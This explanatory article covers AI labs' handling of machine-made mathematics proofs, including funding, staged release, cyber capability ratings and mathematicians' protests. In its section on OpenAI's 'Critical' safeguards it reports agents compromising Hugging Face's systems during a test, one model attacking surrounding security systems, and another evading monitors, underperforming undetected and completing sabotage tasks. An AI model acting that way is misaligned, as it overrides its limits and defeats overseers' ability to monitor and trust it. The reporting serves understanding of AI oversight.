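Most of the work of understanding the proofs falls to people who had no part in producing them. Even a specialist in a neighbouring field can fail to follow one. 凤凰网 reports that Justin Solomon, a computer scientist at MIT, started reading OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and gave up within the first few pages. Several experts may have to work on a proof like that before any of them can explain it to others, and $40,000 won't pay for their time for long.

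The amount of work left to experts also depends on how a lab releases its results. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suggested that OpenAI should have published the Lean-verified manuscripts first and asked for help with the rest separately. Readers who wanted to learn a new method could then have started with theorems they could trust, and those who enjoy hunting for errors would have known where to look. A few days of sorting at OpenAI might have saved more expert time than a workshop could pay for.

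If the next models explain results better, $15 million will also pay for more than the calculation above suggests, though someone will still have to check the explanations. The money is probably enough for the most important results but far too little for the whole collection.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT praised OpenAI for correcting its errors quickly, but thought regaining mathematicians' trust would take more work. More money alone is unlikely to restore that trust.

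### Can the labs steer research without choosing the grants?

Because the foundation controls the awards, OpenAI can't reject an application from a critic. But a lab can influence what mathematicians work on in other ways.

A fund for understanding AI results will lead people to work on questions that OpenAI selected and its model happened to solve, even if nobody at the company sees a grant application. The foundation could reduce this effect by also supporting workshops on broader subjects, with the machine-made proof as only one part.

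Providing access to models gives the labs another kind of influence. A cash grant belongs to the researcher for its full term, but a company can usually change the price, limits or abilities of its models at any time. A group that has built two years of work around Claude credits may hesitate to criticise Anthropic in public, even if Anthropic would never punish it. In March 2026, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues recommended in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* that mathematicians protect their intellectual autonomy and build academic infrastructure. Computers and open models that universities control would make it easier to take a lab's money without depending on the lab.

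Companies were already funding mathematics before the Simons programme. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* lists OpenAI among the supporters of a Stanford symposium on AI and the future of mathematics, alongside Renaissance Philanthropy and two financial firms. Organisers of such events routinely take sponsorship, and there is no sign that OpenAI controlled what anyone said. Still, a company that helps pay for discussion of its own effects may influence who gets invited and which questions seem polite to ask.

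Nobody appears to have reported pressure on a recipient of the Simons money, but there are no known recipients yet, so this is weak evidence that no pressure exists. The foundation could make pressure easier to detect by publishing every award with its source of funding. It could also state in each grant that recipients may criticise the companies and use any model they like. The advisory group went further by having its own members accept no payment, but postdoctoral researchers need an income.

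### Which problems lose attention?

An expert who spends five months on a machine-written proof has five fewer months for other work. In a field with perhaps a dozen specialists, a single long-term group could take up much of the available attention.

Some mathematicians already thought that AI was distorting their field's priorities. In September 2025, 60 people from 10 countries spent a week in the Dutch city of Leiden discussing the mechanisation of mathematics, and 16 of them began drafting a declaration of principles. In Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, one of the drafters warns against a "distorted image of the purposes and priorities of mathematics", whose main goal is to expand human understanding. Work on explaining the October results serves that goal. But if most new money for mathematics is tied to AI, people who study questions that no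 AI lab has worked on may conclude that their work matters less.

Mathematicians have long put their own work aside to study the proof of a famous theorem, and they often came back with a method they could use. The zeta-function proof would have drawn number theorists away from other problems even if OpenAI had paid for nothing. The Simons money is more likely to affect people who would not otherwise have looked at these papers, including students and early-career researchers who need a grant. The foundation could ask these applicants to explain how their work would help with problems outside the collection. It could also spend more on hiring new people than on borrowing established ones, though 26 extra positions would not change much across all of mathematics.

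### What the Harvard summit wanted from the labs

A week after the Simons announcement, one of the five working groups at the Harvard summit dealt only with how mathematicians should work with AI companies. Harvard CMSA's report recommends "sustained partnerships, guided by the mathematics community" between universities, industry and government. These partnerships are meant to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety, and to put people first, especially trainees.

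This is a friendlier position than AHM's. Some of the summit's participants came from industry, which may have affected the tone. But the participants and the advisory group agree that mathematicians should decide the direction of the work.

The summit put more emphasis than the advisory group on moving people between universities and other employers, and recommended flexible leave, joint appointments and internships. A mathematician who spent a year inside a lab could learn how its models work and might persuade colleagues there to write better papers. But the lab would be employing her and would have an interest in what she said about those papers. The advisory group's approach keeps mathematicians more distant from the lab, but it gives them less information and leaves them dependent on what the lab chooses to publish.

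The report also recommends keeping room for mathematics that doesn't depend on AI tools. This would help with the worry about attention, but only if universities and funders pay for it. The Simons programme does not seem designed to fund such work.

For young mathematicians, the recommendations on credit may matter as much as the funding. Someone who spends five months making a machine-written proof readable will need a job afterwards, and hiring committees have traditionally rewarded people for proving things first. The summit recommends that they count making a verified AI proof of a significant result readable as an important contribution. It also recommends that departments value independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with an AI-generated result, so that a student doesn't lose credit for years of work because a model produced the result in three hours.

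According to the report, many of these changes will temporarily add to faculty workloads, since judging an explanation takes longer than counting theorems. The foundation can pay for the five months, but university departments will decide whether the work leads to a permanent job.

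## How does a lab decide when to open the model, and to whom?

The Simons programme can pay people to study the October manuscripts, but only OpenAI can let those people use the model that wrote the manuscripts. The company has promised to release it "responsibly". Labs usually do this through staged access, opening a model to successively wider groups with checks before each step. The lab decides when to take the next step. Safety rules, unfinished training, limited computing capacity and competition with other labs all affect the timing.

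### Who gets in, and in what order

A lab's staff use a new model first, though they may have to wait for it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company blocks internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models until they have been through an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. Staff also restrict what the model can reach. OpenAI let the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem run code, but gave them a stored copy of the internet instead of the live one.

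Outside safety testers, which are government institutes and specialist companies that look for dangerous abilities, usually get access next. The lab often gives them the model with its safeguards switched off, to learn what an attacker could do after getting round those safeguards. The testers then hold something quite dangerous. In August, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that would test Astra.

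The lab may then give vetted users in one field access, such as people who defend computer networks, before it opens the model to paying customers and finally to everyone.

| Who can use the model | What the lab checks first | What the lab can limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Does the model respect restrictions, and is the system it runs on isolated? | Tools, internet access, which staff may use it |
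| Outside safety testers | Can the testers run it securely? | Length of the test, where the model runs |
| Vetted users in one field | Who are they, and what do they want it for? | Which sensitive abilities they get, and how much they can use them |
| Paying customers | Do the safeguards hold when people try to trick the model? | Number of requests, sensitive abilities, accounts that look risky |
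| Everyone | Do the safeguards hold with far more users, many of them anonymous? | Number of requests, sensitive abilities |

Labs don't always follow this order. They may skip a group, or open different abilities of one model at different times. The limits work only while the model runs on computers the lab controls. If a lab publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and remove the safeguards, and the lab can't take the weights back.

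OpenAI first tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English. In February, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not take it back. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved applicants send it text, which is how most staged access now works. This allowed OpenAI to watch how people used the model and cut off anyone who abused it.

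### Why a model that proves theorems can also break into computers

Many of the abilities that help with a proof also help with hacking. To settle an open problem, a model has to try several approaches, notice when one has failed, write code to test a guess and keep track of a long argument for hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees hacking ability increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Astra fits this pattern, although AISI was not writing about mathematics. OpenAI published the model's ten proofs on 1 August 2026, and on 7 August it announced that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

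A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions in OpenAI's safety framework:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating on its release in mid-November. AISI then published its own evidence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew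 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

AISI said the results support the "Critical" rating for both models. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what someone could do after stealing a model or defeating its safeguards, rather than what an ordinary customer could do. A lab has to plan for both kinds of user.

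"Critical" doesn't mean that a model can break into anything. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by an outside tester, used tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the top tier. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed between 14% and 17% in each of the lower three tiers. (Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the tiers are only a rough guide to difficulty for a model.)

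Reading a proof doesn't give anyone these abilities, so OpenAI could publish Astra's theorems in August while it was still building the model's safeguards. New attacks on cryptography are an exception, because the result itself may be dangerous.

### What OpenAI requires at the "Critical" level

OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a "Critical" model during development as well as before release, so a lab can't meet the requirement just by withholding the model.

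OpenAI says such a model could cause severe harm if people misused it or if it took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Some of OpenAI's agents had recently taken such unauthorised actions when, while running a cybersecurity test, they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

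For development, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt risky activity. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standards. OpenAI took over a month to get from the first proofs to a releasable product, and spent some of that time on these internal safeguards.

Before release, OpenAI tested whether Astra would refuse banned requests for help with hacking, even when testers tried to trick it. Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, OpenAI added separate programs that look for abuse, and it makes the model refuse more kinds of request from accounts that seem risky. OpenAI also tested for danger from the model itself, using a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models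 very hard tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its normal safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

These results are good, but the same round of testing also showed that Astra could evade its monitors when OpenAI told it to try. It could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI said that Astra is generally less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Still, staged access depends on testing what a model can do and how it behaves. If a model can hide an ability, the lab may open the model to the next group too early.

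OpenAI writes the framework, runs most of the tests and judges whether it has passed. Under the April 2025 version, an internal group of safety staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside testers can inform the decision, but the framework doesn't let them block it. Their findings may also come out too late for customers to take into account. According to Constantin, AISI had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra by 13 November, before the model came out, but customers didn't get the report until about two weeks after the launch.

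### GPT-6 Astra went from proofs to customers in 38 days

When OpenAI published Astra's ten proofs on 1 August, outsiders could not use the model and the company had not announced a release date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just shown Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* that the model would probably be the first to go through a planned US framework under which labs would submit models to the federal government before releasing them. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would also have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's abilities.

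On 1 September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The early access was meant to let businesses fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). On 8 September, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that companies could buy access through Amazon's cloud service.

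When OpenAI opened Astra on 8 September, it kept advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. Without that limit, the five-day head start would have been almost useless, because five days is very little time to fix anything in a large company's network. The Daybreak Blue programme was to extend the testers' access to more people who defend computer systems. Most customers got Astra for writing, coding and mathematics, without its full hacking ability.

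Mathematicians who wanted to try the model behind the August proofs waited a little over a month, and they may not have got quite the same model, since OpenAI had used an internal version. The safeguards can also disrupt mathematical work, such as a three-hour search for a proof. OpenAI warned that its monitors might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. When this happens in ChatGPT, the user may have to review an action before the model continues, while a task sent through the API stops.

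### Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to people who could fix software

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to large companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain widely used software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable one.

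The model's test results made the caution look reasonable. AISI had an earlier simulated network, smaller and weakly defended, where a full attack took 32 steps. That month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Restricting the model gave defenders a few months at most. AISI later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level and could finish the same simulated attack. By July, researchers outside OpenAI were using GPT-5.5 Pro to work on proofs. It had safeguards that AISI's tests did not reflect, so an attacker was still worse off than a Glasswing partner. But holding back a model gives defenders little advantage once a competitor sells one that is about as capable. Limited access also did not settle every official worry about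 Mythos. Semafor reported that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on the model on 3 September, the day of Astra's release.

Both labs sensibly give security specialists early access because they can fix the flaws the model finds. Mathematicians can't offer this protection, so if a lab admits people according to how much danger they can prevent, mathematicians will get access late, even though they need to use the model to understand its theorems and are unlikely to misuse it.

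### Unfinished training, scarce computing and commercial timing

Some delays happen mainly because a model is unfinished rather than dangerous. When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof in September, the model was still in training and improving. A lab that releases a model at this point has to test a version it will soon replace. If it keeps training, it also has to repeat many of the tests, because new abilities may appear and old safeguards may stop working. Staff can also cope with a model that changes mid-project, as OpenAI's did during the Navier–Stokes work, more easily than thousands of customers can.

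Computing capacity limits how many people a lab can serve. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios, and a company can't use the same chips to train its next model and answer customers' questions at the same time. Safeguards also use computing capacity, and OpenAI says monitoring every use of Astra in which the model operates tools has a "significant compute cost".

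In under a week in September, OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. Willison calculated that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of them, or $6.5 million at the same price, went on the Navier–Stokes problem. A typical October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, according to a rough conversion by Leech and colleagues. The computing OpenAI used in September could therefore have covered at least 15,000 questions of the October kind, enough for 5,000 mathematicians to ask three each.

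A shortage of computing power is a good reason not to open the model to every ChatGPT customer, but a poor one for keeping out a few thousand mathematicians. OpenAI has not said that computing power is the obstacle.

A lab's commercial plans can speed up or delay a release. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, and Semafor said the company was striving to regain the initiative. A lab in that position wants customers to have its best model soon. But if its current product is already selling, it may prefer to wait until the next one is cheap enough to run at a profit. OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September, two weeks before it published the October manuscripts. Outsiders can't tell how much such plans delayed the Navier–Stokes model, because labs rarely give commercial reasons for withholding a model.

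### What has happened to the Navier–Stokes model?

By 5 December 2026, OpenAI had not announced a release of the Navier–Stokes model under any name. It had given no release date, list of conditions or safety rating for the model. Its last public statement on the subject appears to be the promise of 6 October.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in between, could be the Navier–Stokes model or a descendant of it, and the dates are some evidence for this. OpenAI says it had been training the Navier–Stokes model since 28 August, the same day it restarted a large training run that it had paused for safety reasons. It describes the larger runs it held back as being for "future versions of Astra". If these are the same run, the Navier–Stokes model was a future version of Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the next version the public saw.

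But OpenAI has never said that the two runs are the same. In its posts of 8 September, OpenAI (2026) called the Navier–Stokes model "next-generation", which is an odd description for a model that would become version 6.2 of an existing line. If GPT-6.2 Astra was the model people were waiting for, the company also had a good reason to say so, since it would have kept a public promise. No source says they are the same, and it is not known whether they are related.

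Outsiders can't easily find out by experiment. A mathematician could give GPT-6.2 Astra the October problems and see how many it solves, but the proofs have been public since 6 October and the model may have been trained on them. Another obstacle is that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. Even a high score would show only that the models have similar abilities.

If the Navier–Stokes model is still internal, OpenAI probably has to treat it as at least "Critical", because it is "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra and hacking ability has tended to rise with general ability. That alone wouldn't explain the wait, since OpenAI took 27 days from its first warning about GPT-6 Astra to the limited release, and some of the safeguards it built should work for later models. The new model may need better safeguards. OpenAI may also have slowed down on purpose, as it wrote in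 September that it was concentrating on understanding the model and using what it learned to "guide and pace" further advances.

OpenAI could open the model to mathematicians without opening it to everyone. It already does something similar with Daybreak Blue, which gives vetted people an ability that most customers lack. A version for mathematics would give vetted people the model's mathematical ability while blocking its hacking ability. That block would have to be reliable. Astra still complied with one in 12 banned requests before the other safeguards came into play, so OpenAI might not want to depend on such a block for a stronger model.

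A more cautious scheme would have mathematicians send their questions to OpenAI, whose staff would run the model and return the proofs. The mathematicians would never control the model, so they would have little chance to misuse it, and OpenAI would take roughly the same risks as when it ran 4,000 problems of its own. Mathematicians could ask the model to explain a step in one of the October papers, which is what many of them want most. But they would have to show OpenAI their unpublished ideas, and some would refuse after the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes work.

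### Free ChatGPT for academics

OpenAI's main scheme for researchers gives them access to the company's public models. OpenAI launched it in July 2026 with *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, promising free access to 100,000 people through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Early participants included researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study, which now hosts the advisory group. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then among OpenAI's strongest public models, and invite up to four collaborators.

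On 16 November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* doubled the target to 200,000 people. The company offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, with applications from 23 November. Each grant covers a researcher and up to two collaborators, so the new round could reach 150,000 people.

The new terms are less generous to each academic. According to OpenAI's guide for applicants, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, grants approved after 16 November provide ChatGPT Plus for up to 12 months. Earlier participants keep their original terms. Plus is a cheaper tier than Pro, and OpenAI used three hours of Pro thinking as its measure of the average October result. An academic with a free Plus account therefore can't count on matching that effort, even if the model is public.

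Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution and have published in their field in the past three years. Mathematics is one of seven eligible fields. Doctoral students can join only as collaborators. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on what participants share, which may reassure people who want to discuss an unfinished proof. It may still study how they use the service.

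The guide doesn't name the models participants can use, and it warns that these may differ from the ones ordinary customers get. OpenAI promised GPT-6 Astra to Plus customers in September, so researchers may well have a "Critical" model for free. But the terms don't offer them an internal model, so the scheme does little to address the complaint that labs have better tools than anyone else for working on open problems.

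In July, OpenAI wrote that it wanted researchers to choose their own questions and did not plan to solve every scientific problem itself. Eleven weeks later, it published results from a model it had tried on about 4,000 problems, but no outside researcher could use that model.

### What California and New York require

Neither California nor New York requires a lab to get permission before releasing a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

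New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident. If OpenAI releases the Navier–Stokes model next year, it will have to comply with both laws.

California's law also covers models that a lab keeps to itself. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state doesn't have to publish these summaries, so mathematicians can't use them to find out why OpenAI is still holding the model back. Neither law requires a lab to give researchers access to a model just because it has published the model's results.

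## Should labs work on open problems with models that others cannot use?

No law stops a lab from trying an unreleased model on open problems, so mathematicians who object have to persuade the labs. On 29 September, before recommending anything about publication, the advisory group AGMAI wrote that it did not endorse the practice and asked labs "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models".

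The group was describing models that are "inaccessible to the broader scientific community", so a lab could presumably comply by waiting until outsiders can use the model. Taken literally, though, the group's wording would also cover ChatGPT, which is proprietary.

The labs continued this work after the request. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later. It had probably done most of the work on them before the request, but it said it would continue. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal model.

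### How labs could outrun everyone else

Constantin quotes the group's warning that research with internal models could create a "two-tier system", in which the labs keep getting further ahead of other mathematicians.

A lab has a head start while others cannot use its model. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said it had brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was talking about software products, where companies expect this sort of competition. In mathematics, the lab is competing with university researchers, and the first person to prove a theorem gets most of the credit. OpenAI's head start with the Navier–Stokes model had lasted three months by 5 December, unless that model is GPT-6.2 Astra under another name.

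Outsiders can't repeat a lab's work with a model they can't use. They can rerun a Lean check of a proof, but if OpenAI reports that its model found the proof from one prompt in three hours, nobody outside the company can give the model the same prompt to see whether it does so again.

People who have spent years on one problem have the most to lose. A professor can usually turn to another question, but a student in the third year of a doctorate may not have time to start again. The student also loses some of the training that the problem was meant to provide. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration signed on 11 September and posted by Tao (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners explain that they often choose students' problems mainly to develop the students' skills.

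Timothy Gowers, a member of the advisory group, recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he found that if you take the differences between successive nth powers, then the differences between those, and so on, you always reach a constant sequence. For example, the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 and 6. When a teacher reached the subject years later, he understood it much better because of this. A child can still learn this way from a solved problem, but a supervisor will hesitate to set a thesis question when the answer is online.

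Two researchers raise similar worries in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), a Korean news article. Sang-il Oum of the Institute for Basic Science fears that people who run a model on huge numbers of problems and solve a few will stifle new growth in the field. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, thinks that easy answers from language models deprive students of the chance to look at a problem from several angles. Kwon's worry applies even more to public models, because those are the ones students use.

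The last part of the argument is that the lab gets the publicity while mathematicians check the proof and work out what it means. AGMAI calls such burdens "negative externalities", the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. The founding complaint of the Association for Human Mathematics, stated on its website, is that the industry "has chosen mathematics to advertise the capabilities of their products". Publicity also gives labs a reason to pursue famous problems and to hurry, as when OpenAI rushed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem after a rumour.

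The group also said, in Capucci's (2026) summary, that labs would help mathematics more if they simply gave all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. The group took a similar view of results. On 27 October, when a committee had OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof and the public did not, theHigherGeometer quoted a new AGMAI statement that understanding should develop in the open, "with everyone given the same access". The group saw no scientific reason to delay releasing the proof, since OpenAI had said that the Lean proof was complete.

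### A declaration, a boycott call and 25 Fields medallists

Mathematicians began to organise well before the advisory group existed. The week-long meeting in Leiden in 2025 led to the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, an 11-page document that Sloman (2026) covered in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* on 2 June. Its main demands are that researchers disclose their use of AI, that all papers go through peer review, and that governments and institutions put universities and companies on an equal footing, for example with public funding and legal resources.

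Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Sloman that companies often keep key details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. The answers to those problems were already known, so the secrecy did other people little harm. By the time Sloman's article appeared, OpenAI had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which had been an open problem.

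The next dispute was about a "Mathathon" that undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) were planning. A hundred teams would have 40 hours to solve open problems with frontier models, and Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in AI credits. The Caltech Mathathon website first gave the dates as 9 to 11 October, and the organisers later moved the start to 30 October.

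In *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), Chu, Reynolds, King and colleagues asked the organisers to cancel the event. They wrote that AI companies treat research mathematics as "an advertising opportunity" and leave mathematicians to verify, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay. Researchers working on the same problems might have to abandon their projects, even if their own approaches would have led to other insights. The signatories also worried that taking part could damage students' reputations.

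The letter gathered 771 signatures. OpenAI withdrew from the Mathathon on 10 September, two days after it announced the Navier–Stokes proof. The organisers did not give up straight away, since a later episode of the podcast Learning Curve, *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*, links to a page for a "Caltech x SAIR Mathathon".

Some of the criticism was harsh, given that students ran the event. The organisers had planned to have teams defend their results before leading mathematicians, who would judge how well the teams understood their own work. They had also planned to hold back some prizes until others had verified the results. But people who had not entered the competition would still have had to do that verification.

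The Fields medallists published their declaration the next day. They wrote that the push to use mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September and nearly 8,000 by 22 September, according to Hairer. That is a lot of mathematicians, but we can't tell from the signatures how many others disagreed or took no position.

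The medallists wanted mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently, but did not say how. They did not ask labs to stop, and did not mention access to models. The advisory group made the concrete request 18 days later.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, found this vagueness frustrating. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he writes that nobody should be surprised that companies have commercial goals, and that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produce, so it would be strange to blame machines for getting very good at producing them. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist, agrees in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026) that the labs' goals don't match the goal of understanding, but he thinks the same is true of the mathematical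 community, which has not taken much care to nurture its students and ideas.

Both are right that mathematicians helped create the problem. If hiring committees cared less about who proved a theorem first, a student would lose less when a model proved her theorem before she did. But universities will need years to change how they hire, while a lab can change its testing policy in a week.

### Testing a model or using it for research?

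In its October announcement, OpenAI said the practice was "important to continue" because evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for those fields faster. It also said it wanted to give scientists its best capabilities directly.

A lab needs to know what a model can do before opening it to millions of people. If a model suddenly starts proving famous conjectures, its developer should probably also check how well it can hack.

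But measuring a model takes far fewer than the 4,000 or so problems that OpenAI used. To estimate only the overall rate, roughly 9%, a random sample of 400 would have been enough to place it between about 6% and 12%, and would have produced around 37 result families. Comparing fields would take a larger sample, and OpenAI might also want to see the model's best work on the hardest problems. Still, most of the 4,000 attempts look more like research than testing.

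A lab can justify testing a model on open problems by what it learns about the model. If the aim is research, the lab has to show that the theorems are worth having now, from the lab, rather than a little later from somebody else.

In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the value of the theorems. He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, so a formally verified machine proof adds to what they can do. He notes that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards, and that nobody mourns the challenge now that satellites do the job. Nguyen's employer competes with OpenAI and develops similar systems, so he isn't neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on where he works.

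The comparison with longitude fits some theorems better than others. Sailors needed to know where they were, but nobody urgently needed the October result on the Fourier transform. Number theorists, though, could use the zeta-function theorem as soon as they trusted it.

Gowers also thinks answers have value in themselves. He declined to sign the medallists' declaration because some mathematicians mainly want to understand and others mainly want to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell a large group of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. But he agreed that mathematics faces a crisis, and 12 days later the advisory group he belongs to asked the labs to stop.

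### Five weeks sooner

The benefit of getting a theorem from an internal model depends on how long outsiders would have to wait to use that model. OpenAI published Astra's ten proofs on 1 August and opened the model to customers about five weeks later. If the company had followed the advisory group's request, somebody using the public model might have found the same proofs in the autumn. That would have been a delay of a month or two, which is short for problems that had been stuck for a decade or more.

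But the same reasoning implies that the harm is smaller. If Astra had not solved a student's problem in August, a colleague with a subscription would probably have solved it by the end of the year, since Alpöge solved five of the ten with a public Claude model. Stopping internal tests would have given the student a few more months, and perhaps a fairer chance to be the first to use the model on it.

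A lab's head start matters more the longer it lasts. A lab that holds a model back for six months or a year can work through much of a field before anyone else can use the model.

### What early notice gives mathematicians

Another argument for testing models on open problems is that it gives people time to prepare, which OpenAI said in September it wanted mathematicians to have. A student who learns in September that models can solve problems like hers can change her plans before spending another year on her problem.

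Results on famous open problems are an especially convincing warning because outsiders don't have to trust the company. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), Green writes that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" how worrying the speed of development is. On 16 September, eight days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, to say so. Tao supported the letter, but his collaborations with the AI industry made him ineligible to sign it. Five days earlier, he had signed the medallists' declaration against the use of problems as benchmarks. It is consistent to learn from this evidence and still wish that companies had gathered it differently, but a score on a private test would have been less persuasive.

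A warning doesn't require hundreds of results, though. The ten August proofs and the Navier–Stokes proof had already shown how fast the models were improving. OpenAI's notice of 21 September was less useful because it didn't list the problems the model had solved, and mathematicians had to wait 15 days to learn which ones they were.

### Could labs test models on solved problems instead?

First Proof, the challenge OpenAI entered in February, offers an alternative. Its organisers use research problems that people have already solved but the models shouldn't have seen, so a model can succeed without taking a problem away from anyone.

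First Proof (2026) published its third set of results on 14 October in *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark*. Five AI systems had 24 hours each to work on ten problems without human help. Thirty experts then met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymised answers for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. A system could lose points for an incorrect answer, so giving no answer was better than giving a wrong one.

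GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra that uses much more computing on each problem, solved nine. The experts judged the citations, which a Lean check can't measure, to be adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers.

The test is becoming too easy. In June, the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the previous batch, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. By October, at least one system had solved each of the ten. The organisers know of a solution of at most 12 pages for every problem, so the test can't show whether a model could solve a problem on the scale of Navier–Stokes. Harder private problems are difficult to find, because someone who had just solved a famous one would have to keep the solution secret while the labs took the test.

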